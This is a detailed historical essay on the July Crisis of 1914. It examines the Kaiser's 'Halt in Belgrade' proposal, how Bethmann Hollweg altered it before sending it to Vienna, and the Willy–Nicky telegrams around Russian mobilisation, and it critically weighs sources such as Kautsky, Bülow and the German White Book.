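Austria-Hungary had no military need to declare war so soon. Conrad had told Berchtold that the army would not be ready to invade Serbia until about 12 August. Berchtold's reason for hurrying was diplomatic. When he asked Franz Joseph to approve the declaration on 27 July, he told him that Russia, France and Britain might make another attempt at a peaceful settlement unless a declaration of war cleared up the situation. Tschirschky reported to Berlin that day that Austria-Hungary would declare war on 28 July, or 29 July at the latest, chiefly to remove the basis for any attempt at intervention (German Documents no. 257).

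Berchtold also used a report that Serbian troops had attacked Austro-Hungarian forces at Temes-Kubin on the Danube. On 27 July Macchio cited a skirmish there to Shebeko as a reason it would be difficult to hold off an invasion. The report was unconfirmed, and Berchtold removed it from the declaration after the emperor had approved a text that included it.

Jagow told Goschen on 29 July that he had always had to be careful in advising Austria-Hungary, because any sign of pressure might lead it to rush ahead and present the world with a fait accompli. He said that passing on Grey's suggestion about the Serbian reply might have hastened the declaration of war. Rickard (2007), in *27 July 1914*, also thinks that forwarding the British plan probably helped to rush Austria-Hungary into war. This is unlikely for Grey's request of 27 July, because Tschirschky had reported the decision to declare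 war before Bethmann Hollweg sent that request to Vienna. The general prospect of mediation, which had been under discussion since 24 July, better explains the haste.

Jagow's story also conflicts with another of Szögyény's reports. On 25 July the ambassador had written that German officials saw a great danger that other powers would interfere if Austria-Hungary delayed, and that they urgently advised it to act at once and present the world with a fait accompli. Szögyény's reliability is open to question here too, but Bethmann Hollweg's conduct on 27 July is consistent with the report. He had Tschirschky's warning that Vienna meant to declare war to prevent mediation, but he did not ask Berchtold to wait when he forwarded Grey's request that night.

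## The Kaiser's Halt in Belgrade, 28–29 July

### Wilhelm reads Serbia's reply

Wilhelm read Serbia's reply to the ultimatum on the morning of 28 July and wrote on it that it was a brilliant achievement for a time limit of only 48 hours. He thought that Vienna had won a great moral success, but that the reply "removes every ground for war" and Giesl might as well have stayed in Belgrade. He added that he would never have ordered mobilisation after such an answer.

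This was a sharp change. As late as 25 July, according to Kautsky's *The Guilt of William Hohenzollern*, Wilhelm had written of trampling on the feet of the Serbian "rabble". Austria-Forum suggests three possible reasons: he suddenly saw the full risk, he realised that Britain might join Germany's enemies, or he wanted to show the outside world that he desired peace. The last is the least likely, because he was writing for his own officials. He remained uneasy. On 29 July he read a report from the German military plenipotentiary in St Petersburg. Prince Trubetzkoi, a member of the Tsar's suite, had told the plenipotentiary that Austria-Hungary would bear a heavy responsibility if it caused a European war by ignoring Serbia's goodwill. Wilhelm noted in the margin that this had worried him since he read Serbia's reply.

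The foreign ministry had received the reply on 27 July. Yellin, in a popular retelling on the website Daily Kos, writes that Bethmann Hollweg and Jagow deliberately let Wilhelm sleep so that he could not intervene before Austria-Hungary declared war. They had a motive, since Tschirschky had told them that the declaration was coming. But the clerks' slow copying also delayed the reply, so the delay alone is weak evidence of a plot.

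### What Wilhelm proposed

At 10 a.m. on 28 July Wilhelm wrote a letter with instructions for a proposal to Vienna. The German Documents (no. 293) give Jagow as the recipient, though Kautsky names Bethmann Hollweg in his own book.

Wilhelm began by saying that Serbia had met Austria-Hungary's wishes in substance and that the two sides could settle the few remaining reservations by negotiation. Serbia had announced its capitulation to the world, he said, so there was no longer any reason for war.

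The Kaiser did not trust the Serbs to keep their word, however, and described them in crude terms as born liars. He therefore wanted Austria-Hungary to use what he called a *douce violence*, or gentle force, by occupying Belgrade as a pledge until Serbia had carried out what it had agreed to. He compared this with the way German troops had stayed in France after the war of 1870–71 until the French paid their indemnity.

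Wilhelm's other reason for an occupation was the mood of the Austro-Hungarian army. It was mobilising for the third time in a few years, and he expected dangerous resentment against the Habsburg dynasty if it went home again with nothing to show for it. He thought the soldiers needed a visible success and the knowledge that they had at least stood on foreign soil. Kautsky finds it shocking that Wilhelm made peace depend on satisfying the vanity of officers. This is a fair criticism of Wilhelm's priorities, but Vienna would have been even less likely to accept a proposal that gave the army nothing.

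Wilhelm wanted the German government to congratulate Austria-Hungary, tell it that no reason for war remained, and suggest the temporary occupation as a guarantee. "On this basis I am ready to mediate for peace in Austria", he wrote. He would reject different proposals or protests from other states, and would help keep the peace in his own way. He also had his adjutant, General von Plessen, write to Moltke that Serbia had essentially granted all the demands and that Austria-Hungary no longer had cause for war.

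Wilhelm's offer to mediate was odd, since he was the ally of one side, had not consulted the other, and meant to exclude the governments that Serbia might have trusted. When Trubetzkoi suggested sending the disputed points to the powers or to The Hague, Wilhelm wrote "Idiotic" in the margin. His one advantage over Grey was that Austria-Hungary could hardly risk a war with Russia without German support. If he told Franz Joseph plainly that he saw no reason for war, the Austrians would have to take notice.

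The Kaiser's letter did not make clear when the occupation should end. In one sentence he wanted it to guarantee the promises Serbia had made, and in another he wanted it to last until Serbia fulfilled the demands. These were different conditions, because Serbia had refused the sixth demand, on the murder inquiry. He probably meant the promises, since he thought negotiation could settle Serbia's reservations. But he did not say who would judge whether Serbia had kept them. France had owed a fixed sum, so anyone could check when it had paid and German troops had to leave, as they did in 1873, but there was no similar measure of whether Serbia had suppressed hostile propaganda.

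Wilhelm's plan also required Russia to accept Austro-Hungarian troops in Belgrade for an unknown period, but he did not mention Russia or explain why it would agree.

The German journal *Deutsche Politik* printed the letter in July 1919 and concluded that Wilhelm had not wanted even a war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Its text left out two phrases in which he stressed how submissive Serbia's surrender was. Kautsky restored them and answered that, at most, Wilhelm did not want the war at that moment. Kautsky seems to be right, given what Wilhelm was writing three days before the letter.

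### What Bethmann Hollweg sent to Vienna

That evening Bethmann Hollweg telegraphed Tschirschky a proposal (German Documents, no. 323) that kept Wilhelm's central idea but changed much of the rest.

| | Wilhelm's letter (no. 293) | Bethmann Hollweg's telegram (no. 323) |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia's reply | Removes every reason for war | Goes so far that Austria-Hungary will lose European opinion if it refuses all compromise |
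| What Austria-Hungary should do | Accept that it has won, and take a pledge | Tell Russia that it wants no Serbian territory and plans only a temporary occupation |
| Area to occupy | Belgrade, or part of Serbia | Belgrade and certain other places |
| Purpose of the occupation | To make Serbia keep its promises | To make Serbia fulfil Austria-Hungary's demands completely, with guarantees for the future |
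| Points still in dispute | Settle them by negotiation | No mention |
| Wilhelm's part | Ready to mediate | No mention |
| Comparison with France after 1871 | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No mention | Must carry the blame if the war spreads |
| Date of the attack | No mention | Not before 12 August |

The most serious omission was Wilhelm's own position. Berchtold had relied on the German emperor's promise of support since 5 July, but the chancellor's telegram to him was about public opinion. It contained no hint that Wilhelm thought the war had lost its purpose or that he had offered to mediate.

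Bethmann Hollweg also changed what Austria-Hungary had to do. Wilhelm wanted it to stop at Belgrade and negotiate the rest, but the chancellor's version only required it to tell Russia that its aims were limited. Because Bethmann Hollweg did not define the "other places", Conrad could have given that assurance and still planned a large campaign. The conditions for withdrawal were also harsher, since complete fulfilment of the demands included the sixth demand. Wilhelm's wording could also be read this way, but the chancellor removed the sentence about negotiation, which had counted against that reading.

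Bethmann Hollweg's additions mainly concerned who would be blamed for a war. He complained that the Austro-Hungarian government had not told Germany its intentions despite repeated questions. Because the Austro-Hungarian army could not attack before 12 August, he expected Germany to spend the next two weeks fending off proposals for mediation and conferences. If Germany kept refusing them, the whole world, and eventually the German people, would hold it responsible for a world war. He argued that Germany could not successfully fight on three fronts while bearing that blame, so the responsibility for any wider war had to fall on Russia "in all circumstances".

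Bethmann Hollweg saw some chance that Russia would accept a limited occupation. Sazonov had conceded to Pourtalès that Serbia deserved a lesson, and Bethmann Hollweg thought Sazonov might also understand that an army which had mobilised could not turn back at the frontier without losing its honour. If Russia objected, Bethmann Hollweg expected European opinion to turn against it, which would improve the diplomatic and probably the military position of Austria-Hungary and its allies.

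Bethmann Hollweg ended the telegram by instructing Tschirschky to speak to Berchtold emphatically and suggest a corresponding approach to St Petersburg, but to "carefully avoid arousing the impression that we wished to hold Austria back". He explained that the only question was how Austria-Hungary could cut off Greater Serbian propaganda without starting a world war and, if such a war proved unavoidable, how to improve the conditions under which Germany would fight it.

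Tschirschky could not easily urge Austria-Hungary to stop at Belgrade without seeming to hold it back. Wilhelm had rebuked him in early July, so he had good reason to heed the warning against giving that impression.

### From Potsdam to Vienna in eighteen hours

Austria-Hungary telegraphed its declaration of war to Serbia at 11.10 a.m. on 28 July, a little over an hour after Wilhelm wrote his letter. Even an immediate German telegram would have arrived too late to stop it. Wilhelm did not mention the coming declaration, which suggests that his ministers had not told him about it or that he did not realise how close it was.

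Bethmann Hollweg's telegram left Berlin at 10.15 p.m. and arrived at the German embassy in Vienna at 4.30 a.m. on 29 July. The proposal had taken more than eighteen hours to get from Wilhelm to the embassy, about twelve of them before it left Berlin. The journey between Potsdam and Berlin accounts for only a small part of those twelve hours. If the chancellor had sent the telegram in the early afternoon, Tschirschky could have seen Berchtold that evening, before Austro-Hungarian guns began shelling Belgrade during the night.

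Bethmann Hollweg spent part of 28 July with Wilhelm. Count Lerchenfeld, the Bavarian envoy in Berlin, tried to see the chancellor that day and learned that the Kaiser had called him to Potsdam, according to a report that Dirr printed in *Bayerische Dokumente zum Kriegsausbruch und zum Versailler Schuldspruch* (1925). Lerchenfeld did not know what the two men discussed. The chancellor may have persuaded Wilhelm to accept a softer message, in which case the changes were not disobedience. He also could have asked Wilhelm what the letter meant, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood it.

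Later accounts often get the order of events wrong. Wilhelm wrote his letter on the morning of 28 July, the day before Grey put forward his own version, but Austria-Forum describes the halt as a British proposal that Wilhelm suddenly found worth considering. Bülow makes a different mistake, in Germany's favour, by presenting Bethmann Hollweg's telegram as Berlin's immediate response to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war and to its refusal to treat Serbia's reply as a basis for talks. By Bülow's own dates, Berchtold refused on the evening of 29 July, almost a day after Bethmann Hollweg had sent the telegram.

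### What Conrad's army could do

Franz Joseph had signed the order for partial mobilisation on the evening of 25 July. It called up about half the army, starting on 28 July. German officials had known since early July that preparations against Serbia would take sixteen days, so Austria-Hungary would be at war for about two weeks before it could invade.

Conrad planned to invade Serbia from the west, although Belgrade, which faced Austro-Hungarian territory across the Sava and the Danube, looked like the obvious place to start. He was assembling the Fifth and Sixth Armies in Bosnia to attack across the river Drina. The Second Army was to take up positions north of Serbia along the Sava and the Danube, including the stretch opposite Belgrade. Conrad wanted to defeat the Serbian army in the field and considered the capital secondary. His troops crossed the Drina when the invasion began on 12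 August. They did not take Belgrade until 2 December, and they lost it again within two weeks.

A smaller force might have seized Belgrade earlier, since the Serbian government had already left it. But the troops would have had to cross a wide river and then hold an exposed position in front of an undefeated Serbian army. Conrad had not planned such an operation, and improvising one would have interfered with the movement of his main armies. Russian officers disliked partial mobilisation for much the same reason.

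The Second Army made the problem worse. Conrad intended to use it against Serbia only if Russia stayed out, and otherwise needed it in Galicia, on the Russian frontier. He had warned that he must know by the fifth day of mobilisation, 1 August, whether Russia would fight, because after that the trains would be carrying the army too far south. The troops nearest Belgrade were the ones he would need most urgently if the negotiations failed. Keeping them on the Danube to hold the city as a pledge while Russia mobilised would have been a considerable risk.

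The halt therefore could not have worked as Wilhelm seems to have imagined it, with a quick march into the capital followed by talks. But Austria-Hungary could have promised immediately that its army, when ready to move, would go no further than Belgrade. Bethmann Hollweg's version was more practical than Wilhelm's in this respect, because it required a statement that Berchtold could make on 29 July. To reassure Russia, the statement would have needed a precise line on the map and probably a standstill in mobilisation, and the telegram contained neither.

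The two-week delay could also have been useful for diplomacy. Bülow answers the Allies' postwar charge that Germany acted too late by arguing that the German government knew about the 12 August date and so had good reason to believe there was plenty of time to mediate. But on 28 July German officials, including the chancellor in his telegram, treated the delay as a nuisance. Lerchenfeld reported that officials in Berlin were displeased to hear that Austria-Hungary could not attack for fourteen days, or at least ten, and that they feared the enthusiasm in both countries would fade in the meantime.

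### Berchtold postpones his answer

Tschirschky put the proposal to Berchtold on 29 July. Berchtold said he was willing to declare again that Austria-Hungary wanted no Serbian territory, but could not immediately answer the suggestion about limiting military operations. Tschirschky said the matter was urgent. By evening he had heard nothing more, and he reported this to Berlin shortly before midnight (German Documents, no. 388).

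Berchtold had accepted the easy part of the proposal, a promise about territory, but this no longer satisfied Sazonov. He made no commitment on the new part, the limit on the army, and did not send Germany a separate answer later. According to Bülow, the only further response to the proposal was a telegram from Franz Joseph on 31 July, which amounted to a refusal.

Berchtold explained his reasons at a meeting of ministers in Vienna the same day, saying that Austria-Hungary would gain nothing from simply occupying Belgrade. Bülow notes that nobody told Berlin this, and accuses Vienna of exposing its ally to a world war for the sake of a slightly greater success against Serbia. Berchtold and Conrad saw a larger difference, because they had gone to war to remove Serbia as a threat and occupying Belgrade would leave its army intact. Bülow's complaint that they did not tell the Germans so is stronger.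 A clear refusal on 29 July would have shown Bethmann Hollweg that Vienna would not stop at Belgrade, while he still had some time to act.

According to a Serbian document on the website Books of Jeremiah, Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary at the German foreign ministry, told the departing Serbian chargé d'affaires in Berlin on 6 August that Austria-Hungary would probably have been satisfied with occupying Belgrade and would then have negotiated. His remark is poor evidence of what Vienna would have accepted, because he was defending his government after the war had begun and may not have known Berchtold's real opinion.

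### Did Bethmann Hollweg sabotage the proposal?

Critics of Bethmann Hollweg think he deliberately spoiled Wilhelm's proposal. He sent it late, hid its author, removed the statement that there was no cause for war, and told his ambassador not to appear to restrain Austria-Hungary. In his covering message to Grey's request the day before, he was concerned about how a refusal would look. That message fits this explanation, and so does Szögyény's report.

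On 29 July Lichnowsky telegraphed that Grey had again suggested four-power mediation, which Germany had already accepted in principle, but that Grey would be equally pleased if Germany mediated itself. Kautsky notes that officials left these sentences out of the copy they prepared for Wilhelm. He suspects they wanted to hide Germany's acceptance from Wilhelm, though he allows that the omission could have been an accident. If his suspicion is right, the foreign ministry was withholding information from Wilhelm as well as softening his words.

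Kautsky, though a severe critic of the imperial government, admits that it is hard to decide whether the chancellor cared more on 28 July about avoiding a world war or about fighting one under better conditions.

Bülow believes that Bethmann Hollweg was trying to save both the peace and the campaign against Serbia. He points out that the chancellor sent the telegram before Berlin learned of Russia's partial mobilisation and before Grey warned that Britain might not stay neutral, so fear of those dangers cannot explain the telegram. Bülow also cites a report of 29 July in which the Bavarian envoy, Lerchenfeld, wrote that German policy aimed for Austria-Hungary to come out of the affair with more prestige but without a world war. Lerchenfeld was a friendly observer with good contacts and had no obvious reason to invent this.

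The order about holding Austria back also has an innocent explanation if German officials really feared, as Jagow told Goschen, that pressure would make the Austrians rush ahead. Austria had complained for years of having to give way, and might well have listened more readily to advice on how to win than to a request to stop. The concern with blame does not prove bad faith either. Bülow observes that the French government was warning Russia at the same time not to put itself in the wrong by openly mobilising against Germany, and few people would conclude from this alone that France wanted war.

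These are reasonable points, but they do not explain why the chancellor left out Wilhelm's offer to mediate. Berchtold would have found it much harder to put off the German emperor than to put off Tschirschky, and a friendly offer from Wilhelm would not have looked like pressure. Bethmann Hollweg probably left it out because it would have restrained Vienna more than he wanted. Once Wilhelm had told Vienna that no reason for war remained, Germany could hardly go on supporting a campaign to crush Serbia, and the chancellor had not yet given up that aim.

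Deliberate sabotage still seems too strong a description of Bethmann Hollweg's conduct. If he had only wanted to satisfy Wilhelm with a gesture, he would not have needed to tell Tschirschky to speak emphatically, or to explain why Russia might accept the plan. He seems to have wanted a limited war that Russia would tolerate, and to have seen the next best outcome as a general war in which Russia took the blame. He was prepared to ask Austria-Hungary for a declaration that served both purposes, but not yet for any concessions.

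Wilhelm also bears some of the responsibility. He could have telegraphed his opinion directly to Franz Joseph on 28 July, but did not press him for a decision until 30 July. By the evening of 29 July, Bethmann Hollweg was growing impatient with Vienna's silence. He telegraphed again, urging Berchtold to begin talks with Russia on the basis of the proposal (German Documents, no. 385). He wrote that the talks were needed to hold off a general catastrophe "or at any rate to put Russia in the wrong".

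## The Willy–Nicky telegrams and Russian mobilisation, 28 July–1 August

While Bethmann Hollweg's proposal was on its way to Vienna on the night of 28–29 July, Wilhelm and Nicholas began to telegraph each other. They exchanged ten telegrams in four days, writing in English and signing themselves "Willy" and "Nicky". Other proposals had to pass through ambassadors and foreign ministers, but these telegrams went directly between the two people who could order or cancel mobilisation in Germany and Russia. On the evening of 29 July, a telegram from Wilhelm led Nicholas to withdraw an order to mobilise the whole Russian army, but he renewed the order the next day.

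### The ten telegrams

| Sent | From | Message | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July, 1 a.m. | Nicholas | Stop Austria-Hungary from going too far. Pressure in Russia will soon force him to take "extreme measures" | Wilhelm agrees to mediate but defends the war on Serbia |
| 29 July, 1.45 a.m. | Wilhelm | He is using his "utmost influence" to bring Austria-Hungary to an understanding with Russia | Nicholas thanks him |
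| 29 July, 6.30 p.m. | Wilhelm | Russia can remain a spectator and talk to Vienna. Russian military measures would endanger his mediation | Nicholas withdraws the general mobilisation order, without telling Wilhelm |
| 29 July, 8.20 p.m. | Nicholas | Why did the German ambassador use such a different tone? The Austro-Serbian dispute should go to The Hague | Wilhelm denies any difference and does not mention The Hague |
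| 30 July, 1.20 a.m. | Nicholas | Russia decided on its military measures five days ago. Put strong pressure on Austria-Hungary | Wilhelm concludes that Nicholas has misled him |
| 30 July, 3.30 p.m. | Wilhelm | Mobilisation endangers his mediation. Nicholas must bear the responsibility for peace or war | Russia mobilises fully |
| 31 July, about 2 p.m. | Wilhelm | Stop the measures that threaten Germany and Austria-Hungary | Nicholas has already written that he cannot |
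| 31 July, about 2 p.m. | Nicholas | Russian troops will do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary last | Wilhelm does not take up the promise |
| 1 August, 2 p.m. | Nicholas | Promise that German mobilisation does not mean war | Wilhelm refuses to discuss this until Russia answers the German ultimatum |
| 1 August, after 5 p.m. | Wilhelm | Answer at once, and keep Russian troops behind the frontier | None. Germany has declared war |

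*The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* gives the English texts of all ten telegrams. Editors disagree about some of the times, and German writers based an argument on the wrong times. In August 1914 the German government published most of the exchange in the Foreign Office's *The German White-Book* (1914), a pamphlet that blamed Russia and the Tsar for the war. It moved Nicholas's two telegrams from the small hours to 1 p.m. and 1.20 p.m., and dated Wilhelm's warning of 30 July to 1 a.m. These times make it seem that Wilhelm started the correspondence, warned Nicholas during the night about mobilisation, and waited twelve hours for a reply that changed nothing.

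Žukas puts Wilhelm's warning at 3.30 p.m. on 30 July, and its wording suggests that he is right. Wilhelm mentions a "communication by you" that Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary. Nicholas first wrote at 1.20 a.m. that day about military measures already in force, so the warning must be later than that. A telegram sent at 3.30 p.m. left Berlin only a few hours before the Russian order for general mobilisation went out, and can hardly have given Nicholas much time to reconsider.

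The German politician Karl Helfferich relied on the earlier time in *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, where he cited a warning sent at 1 a.m. to show that the Tsar must have known what general mobilisation would mean. Pourtalès's warning to Sazonov on 29 July about mobilisation was better evidence, and it was available to him.

*The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* also places the last two telegrams in the wrong order, with Wilhelm's first. Wilhelm was replying to the telegram that Nicholas had sent at 2 p.m. He thanks Nicholas for it, says he is unable to discuss it, and says that he has mobilised his army, which he did at 5 p.m.

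### Who wrote them, and why the first two crossed

On 28 July Bethmann Hollweg, following advice from the German military attaché in Russia, suggested that the two emperors exchange views by telegraph. According to the historians whom Žukas reviews, Bethmann Hollweg's officials prepared the first message and Wilhelm adjusted it before it left. The German Foreign Office dated it 10.45 p.m. on 28 July, probably when the text was ready, and the telegraph office sent it three hours later. Bethmann Hollweg also prepared Wilhelm's telegram of 30 July.

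Nicholas had meanwhile sent his own appeal at 1 a.m., 45 minutes before Wilhelm's message left. Both men were reacting to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war, and neither had seen the other's message. Nicholas's telegram therefore could not have been a reply to Wilhelm's, although Žukas describes it as one.

The correspondence started badly because the first telegrams crossed, so each man offended the other before knowing his view of the quarrel. Nicholas called the attack on Serbia an "ignoble war" against a weak country. Wilhelm wrote that the spirit that had led Serbs to murder their own king in 1903 still dominated the country, and he expected Nicholas to agree that monarchs had a common interest in punishing the archduke's killers. Wilhelm spent the first half of his next telegram disputing the word "ignoble".

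He also took more than seventeen hours to send it, though the rest of the exchange shows that the telegraph was much quicker. During those hours Nicholas signed the order for general mobilisation.

### Russian preparations, 24–28 July

Russia moved towards general mobilisation in stages. On 24 July its ministers agreed to seek the Tsar's authority to mobilise the four districts facing Austria-Hungary if this became necessary. Nicholas approved the plan in principle the next day, and the army began what its regulations called the "period preparatory to war", a set of measures short of mobilisation. Žukas writes that Russia began a secret partial mobilisation on 24 July, but ministers had only agreed that day to seek authority for one.

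Berlin had nevertheless received at least fifteen reports of Russian preparations by the evening of 28 July. On 25 July General von Chelius, the German military plenipotentiary at the Tsar's court, telegraphed that the troops at the Krasnoe camp had broken off their manoeuvres and returned to garrison, and that military cadets had received their commissions immediately instead of in the autumn. The next day the German military attaché felt certain that Kiev and Odessa had orders to mobilise. On 27 July the German consul in Kovno, a fortress town near the German border, reported that the authorities had declared a state of war there.

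Some of these reports were exaggerated, and Russian officers tried to correct them. On 27 July the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, gave the attaché his word of honour that nobody had issued a mobilisation order, called up a reservist or requisitioned a horse. If Austro-Hungarian troops crossed the Serbian frontier, he said, Russia would mobilise the four districts facing Austria-Hungary, but under no circumstances those on the German border. The attaché asked why Russia would mobilise against Austria-Hungary. According to the report that the German Foreign Office printed, Sukhomlinov shrugged and referred him to the diplomats.

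Austria-Hungary declared war the next day. Sazonov then asked Nicholas for general mobilisation, according to Žukas, who wrongly calls Sazonov prime minister throughout; Ivan Goremykin held that office. Nicholas refused because he feared provoking Germany, but he authorised a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. This was the step Sukhomlinov had described, but Russia took it before any Austro-Hungarian soldier had entered Serbia.

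### The order that Nicholas withdrew, 29–30 July

Sazonov and the generals kept up their pressure, and on 29 July Nicholas signed an order for general mobilisation. Žukas says the Tsar signed it immediately after sending his first telegram to Wilhelm. The order would take effect only when the staff telegraphed it to the districts, and they prepared to do so that evening.

At 3 p.m. the chief of the Russian general staff, who had just come from the Tsar, told the German attaché that nothing had changed since the war minister's statement. He gave his word as an officer that the army had not called up a single man or horse anywhere, and offered to put this in writing. He would not guarantee the future, but said Nicholas did not want mobilisation on the German border. The attaché had detailed reports of reservists joining their units in Warsaw and Vilna, and decided the general was trying to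 mislead him. The statement may have been narrowly true, but if Nicholas had already signed the general order, as Žukas's timing implies, it was also seriously misleading.

On the same day Russian diplomats officially told Berlin that their government had begun a partial mobilisation, in four districts, although the head of the Russian army had told the Germans that no mobilisation had begun.

Wilhelm's 6.30 p.m. telegram reached Nicholas that evening. According to Žukas, who follows the historian Christopher Clark, Nicholas withdrew the general mobilisation order within twenty minutes and allowed mobilisation only against Austria-Hungary. He acted on this short telegram against the advice of his foreign minister and generals, who expected to fight Germany.

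Wilhelm seems never to have learned during the crisis that Nicholas had withdrawn the order for general mobilisation. Nicholas did not mention the order in any of his telegrams, and he could not have claimed credit for withdrawing it without admitting that he had signed it. Wilhelm did receive a report from Chelius about a conversation with Prince Trubetzkoi on 29 July. Trubetzkoi said that a telegram from Wilhelm had made a deep impression on the Tsar, but that Sazonov had convinced Nicholas it was too late to go back on the mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. If Wilhelm had known that he had just halted the mobilisation of the whole Russian army, he would have had a strong argument to use in Vienna and against his own generals.

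The concession also left Russia with a partial mobilisation, the option its staff officers liked least. On 30 July Sazonov told Nicholas that Germany had rebuffed all of Russia's efforts and that Russia had to prepare for war. Nicholas gave way. Žukas says Sazonov had persuaded him by midday, though the mobilisation telegram dates from 6 p.m. That day the French government advised Russia to avoid anything that might provoke Germany to mobilise.

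Russia ordered general mobilisation before Austria-Hungary did, but later accounts often give the wrong date for the Russian order. The German White Book and Helfferich both put it on 31 July, the day Berlin found out. Kautsky writes that the two countries ordered general mobilisation at the same time on the morning of the 31st, and quotes a report by Paléologue explaining the Russian order as a response to the Austrian one.

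This does not settle why Russia mobilised. In a telegram of 30 July, printed by Kautsky, the German plenipotentiary reported his impression that the Russians had acted from anxiety about coming events and had no aggressive intentions. Bethmann Hollweg thought a false report of German mobilisation, which had circulated in Berlin that day, might have contributed to the Russian mobilisation. The rumour could have added to the alarm, but Sazonov had already been asking for general mobilisation for two days.

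### "A very different tone"

At 8.20 p.m. on 29 July, Nicholas telegraphed Wilhelm to ask why Wilhelm's own message had been "conciliatory and friendly" when the one Pourtalès had delivered to Sazonov that day was not. Pourtalès had instructions to point out the dangers of Russian mobilisation. In one conversation that day, he told Sazonov that the decision to mobilise had made any further exchange of ideas extremely difficult, if not impossible, and that the risk of a European war now overshadowed the Serbian question.

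Wilhelm replied that a contradiction was out of the question, since he had "said the same" in his own telegram. That was a fair description of his 6.30 p.m. telegram, which did warn Nicholas about military measures. But Nicholas had probably not read it yet, and seems to have been comparing the ambassador's language with Wilhelm's first telegram, which had offered help with Austria-Hungary and did not mention Russian mobilisation.

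Žukas puts these events in a different order, with Nicholas receiving the 6.30 p.m. telegram, withdrawing the mobilisation order and then complaining about Pourtalès. Russian clocks were an hour ahead of German ones, so if the recorded hours are local, Nicholas had only fifty minutes to receive Wilhelm's message, act on it and compose his own. The phrase "conciliatory and friendly" also suits Wilhelm's first telegram much better than his second. At 1.20 a.m. Nicholas thanked Wilhelm again, this time for a "quick answer", which was presumably the 6.30 p.m. telegram. If so, the two emperors were arguing about different telegrams without realising it.

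The inconsistency Nicholas had noticed was real and originated in Berlin, where Bethmann Hollweg's office had drafted the friendly telegram and was also responsible for the ambassador's instructions. Reassuring a ruler while warning his minister is not unusual in diplomacy, but it works better if somebody explains how the two messages fit together, for example that Germany would press Vienna as long as Russia did not mobilise. Wilhelm came fairly close to saying this in his second telegram. But when Nicholas asked for an explanation, Bethmann Hollweg told Pourtalès to clear up the "alleged discrepancy" with Sazonov, and Wilhelm denied that there was one.

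### The Hague proposal

In the same telegram, Nicholas wrote that it would be right to hand the Austro-Serbian problem over "to the Hague conference". No such conference was sitting, and he presumably meant the arbitration tribunal at The Hague, to which Serbia had offered to submit the dispute in its reply to the ultimatum. He was therefore proposing arbitration rather than mediation. He did not say which of the ten demands the arbitrators should consider, or whether the fighting should stop in the meantime.

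Wilhelm had just dismissed the same idea when it came from Trubetzkoi, and he put an exclamation mark beside it. Next to the request for an explanation of the ambassador's tone he wrote "Now then!!" Kautsky found in the German files that Bethmann Hollweg had immediately telegraphed Pourtalès, without giving a reason, that the Hague idea would "of course be quite out of the question in this case". Wilhelm did not mention The Hague in his next telegram, and Nicholas did not bring it up again.

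The German Foreign Office left the telegram out of the White Book. It printed the other nine, numbering the first five in sequence so that no gap appeared. It also cut the opening of Wilhelm's reply of 30 July, in which he thanked Nicholas for the missing telegram and rejected the complaint about Pourtalès. Those sentences would have made readers wonder what Wilhelm was replying to. After the Russian government published the telegram in January 1915, the Germans said they had considered it unimportant, which is difficult to believe given that they had edited the reply.

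The German White Book includes Serbia's offer to go to arbitration at The Hague, but leaves out that Nicholas had supported the offer and that Germany had turned him down. Those facts would have been awkward in a pamphlet accusing the Tsar of causing the war.

Paléologue and the American lawyer James M. Beck later accused Wilhelm of throwing away a chance of peace. Kautsky is too generous in calling the proposal a direct way to peace, because Austria-Hungary would have had to agree to it. Its government had refused even to discuss the Serbian reply and was unlikely, a day into the war, to let foreign judges decide whether the war could continue.

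The German refusal is still open to criticism because Germany offered nothing in exchange. At least one disputed point, Serbia's legal objection to the sixth demand, was suitable for arbitration. Austria-Hungary answered that it wanted its officials to join only in police investigations, for which there were precedents. Wilhelm could have offered to recommend arbitration of this single question if Nicholas suspended mobilisation. Vienna might well have refused, but the offer would have tested whether Nicholas could stop his army in return for something specific.

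### "Decided five days ago"

At 1.20 a.m. on 30 July Nicholas told Wilhelm that he was sending General Tatishchev to him with instructions. He added that Russia had decided five days earlier on the military measures "which have now come into force", as a defence against Austria-Hungary's preparations. He hoped they would not interfere with Wilhelm's mediation.

Nicholas was apparently referring to the partial mobilisation he had approved in principle on 25 July and put into effect on the 29th. He seems to have meant the remark to reassure Wilhelm that the measures were an earlier precaution and not a response to his offer of help. Wilhelm took it as a confession that Russia had already been mobilising for three days when Nicholas begged him to restrain Austria-Hungary.

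He set out this reasoning later that day in a long note on one of Pourtalès's reports. He asked why Nicholas had appealed to him without mentioning the mobilisation order, and decided that the appeal had been a formality to calm the Tsar's conscience after it was too late. He then concluded that Britain, France and Russia had agreed to use the Serbian quarrel as a pretext for destroying Germany. That morning he had written on a newspaper article that the only way to enforce peace was for Britain to tell Paris and St Petersburg to stay neutral. The note is no. 402 in the second volume of the German Documents, *Vom Eintreffen der serbischen Antwortnote in Berlin bis zum Bekanntwerden der russischen* (1919). He no longer seems to have expected much from his own mediation.

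Wilhelm had some reason to feel deceived. Nicholas wrote in his first telegram that he might have to take extreme measures "very soon", although he had authorised partial mobilisation a few hours earlier, if Žukas's account is correct. The Russian officers' assurances made this look worse. But Wilhelm misread Nicholas's telegram of 30 July when he took it to mean that Russia had been mobilising for five days. Sukhomlinov had also named the four districts to the German attaché on 27 July, so the plan was not a secret.

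In the reply that Bethmann Hollweg prepared for him that afternoon, Wilhelm complained that Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary, which had mobilised only part of its army, and only against Serbia. He did not mention the five days or ask what Nicholas had meant by them, so Nicholas had no opportunity to correct the misunderstanding.

### The Tsar's word of honour, 31 July–1 August

The emperors' telegrams crossed again on 31 July. Wilhelm had heard of serious Russian preparations on Germany's frontier and asked Nicholas to stop them. Nicholas wrote that it was "technically impossible" to halt Russia's preparations, which he said Austria-Hungary's mobilisation had made necessary. But he gave his solemn word that his troops would take no provocative action while "the negociations with Austria on Servia's account" continued.

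The authorised English translation of the White Book misstates this promise by referring to negotiations "between Austria and Servia". Nicholas meant the negotiations between Russia and Austria-Hungary, which had resumed on 30 July. Žukas repeats the mistake and adds that the negotiations had actually ceased. The wrong wording makes it seem that Nicholas's promise had already expired when he made it.

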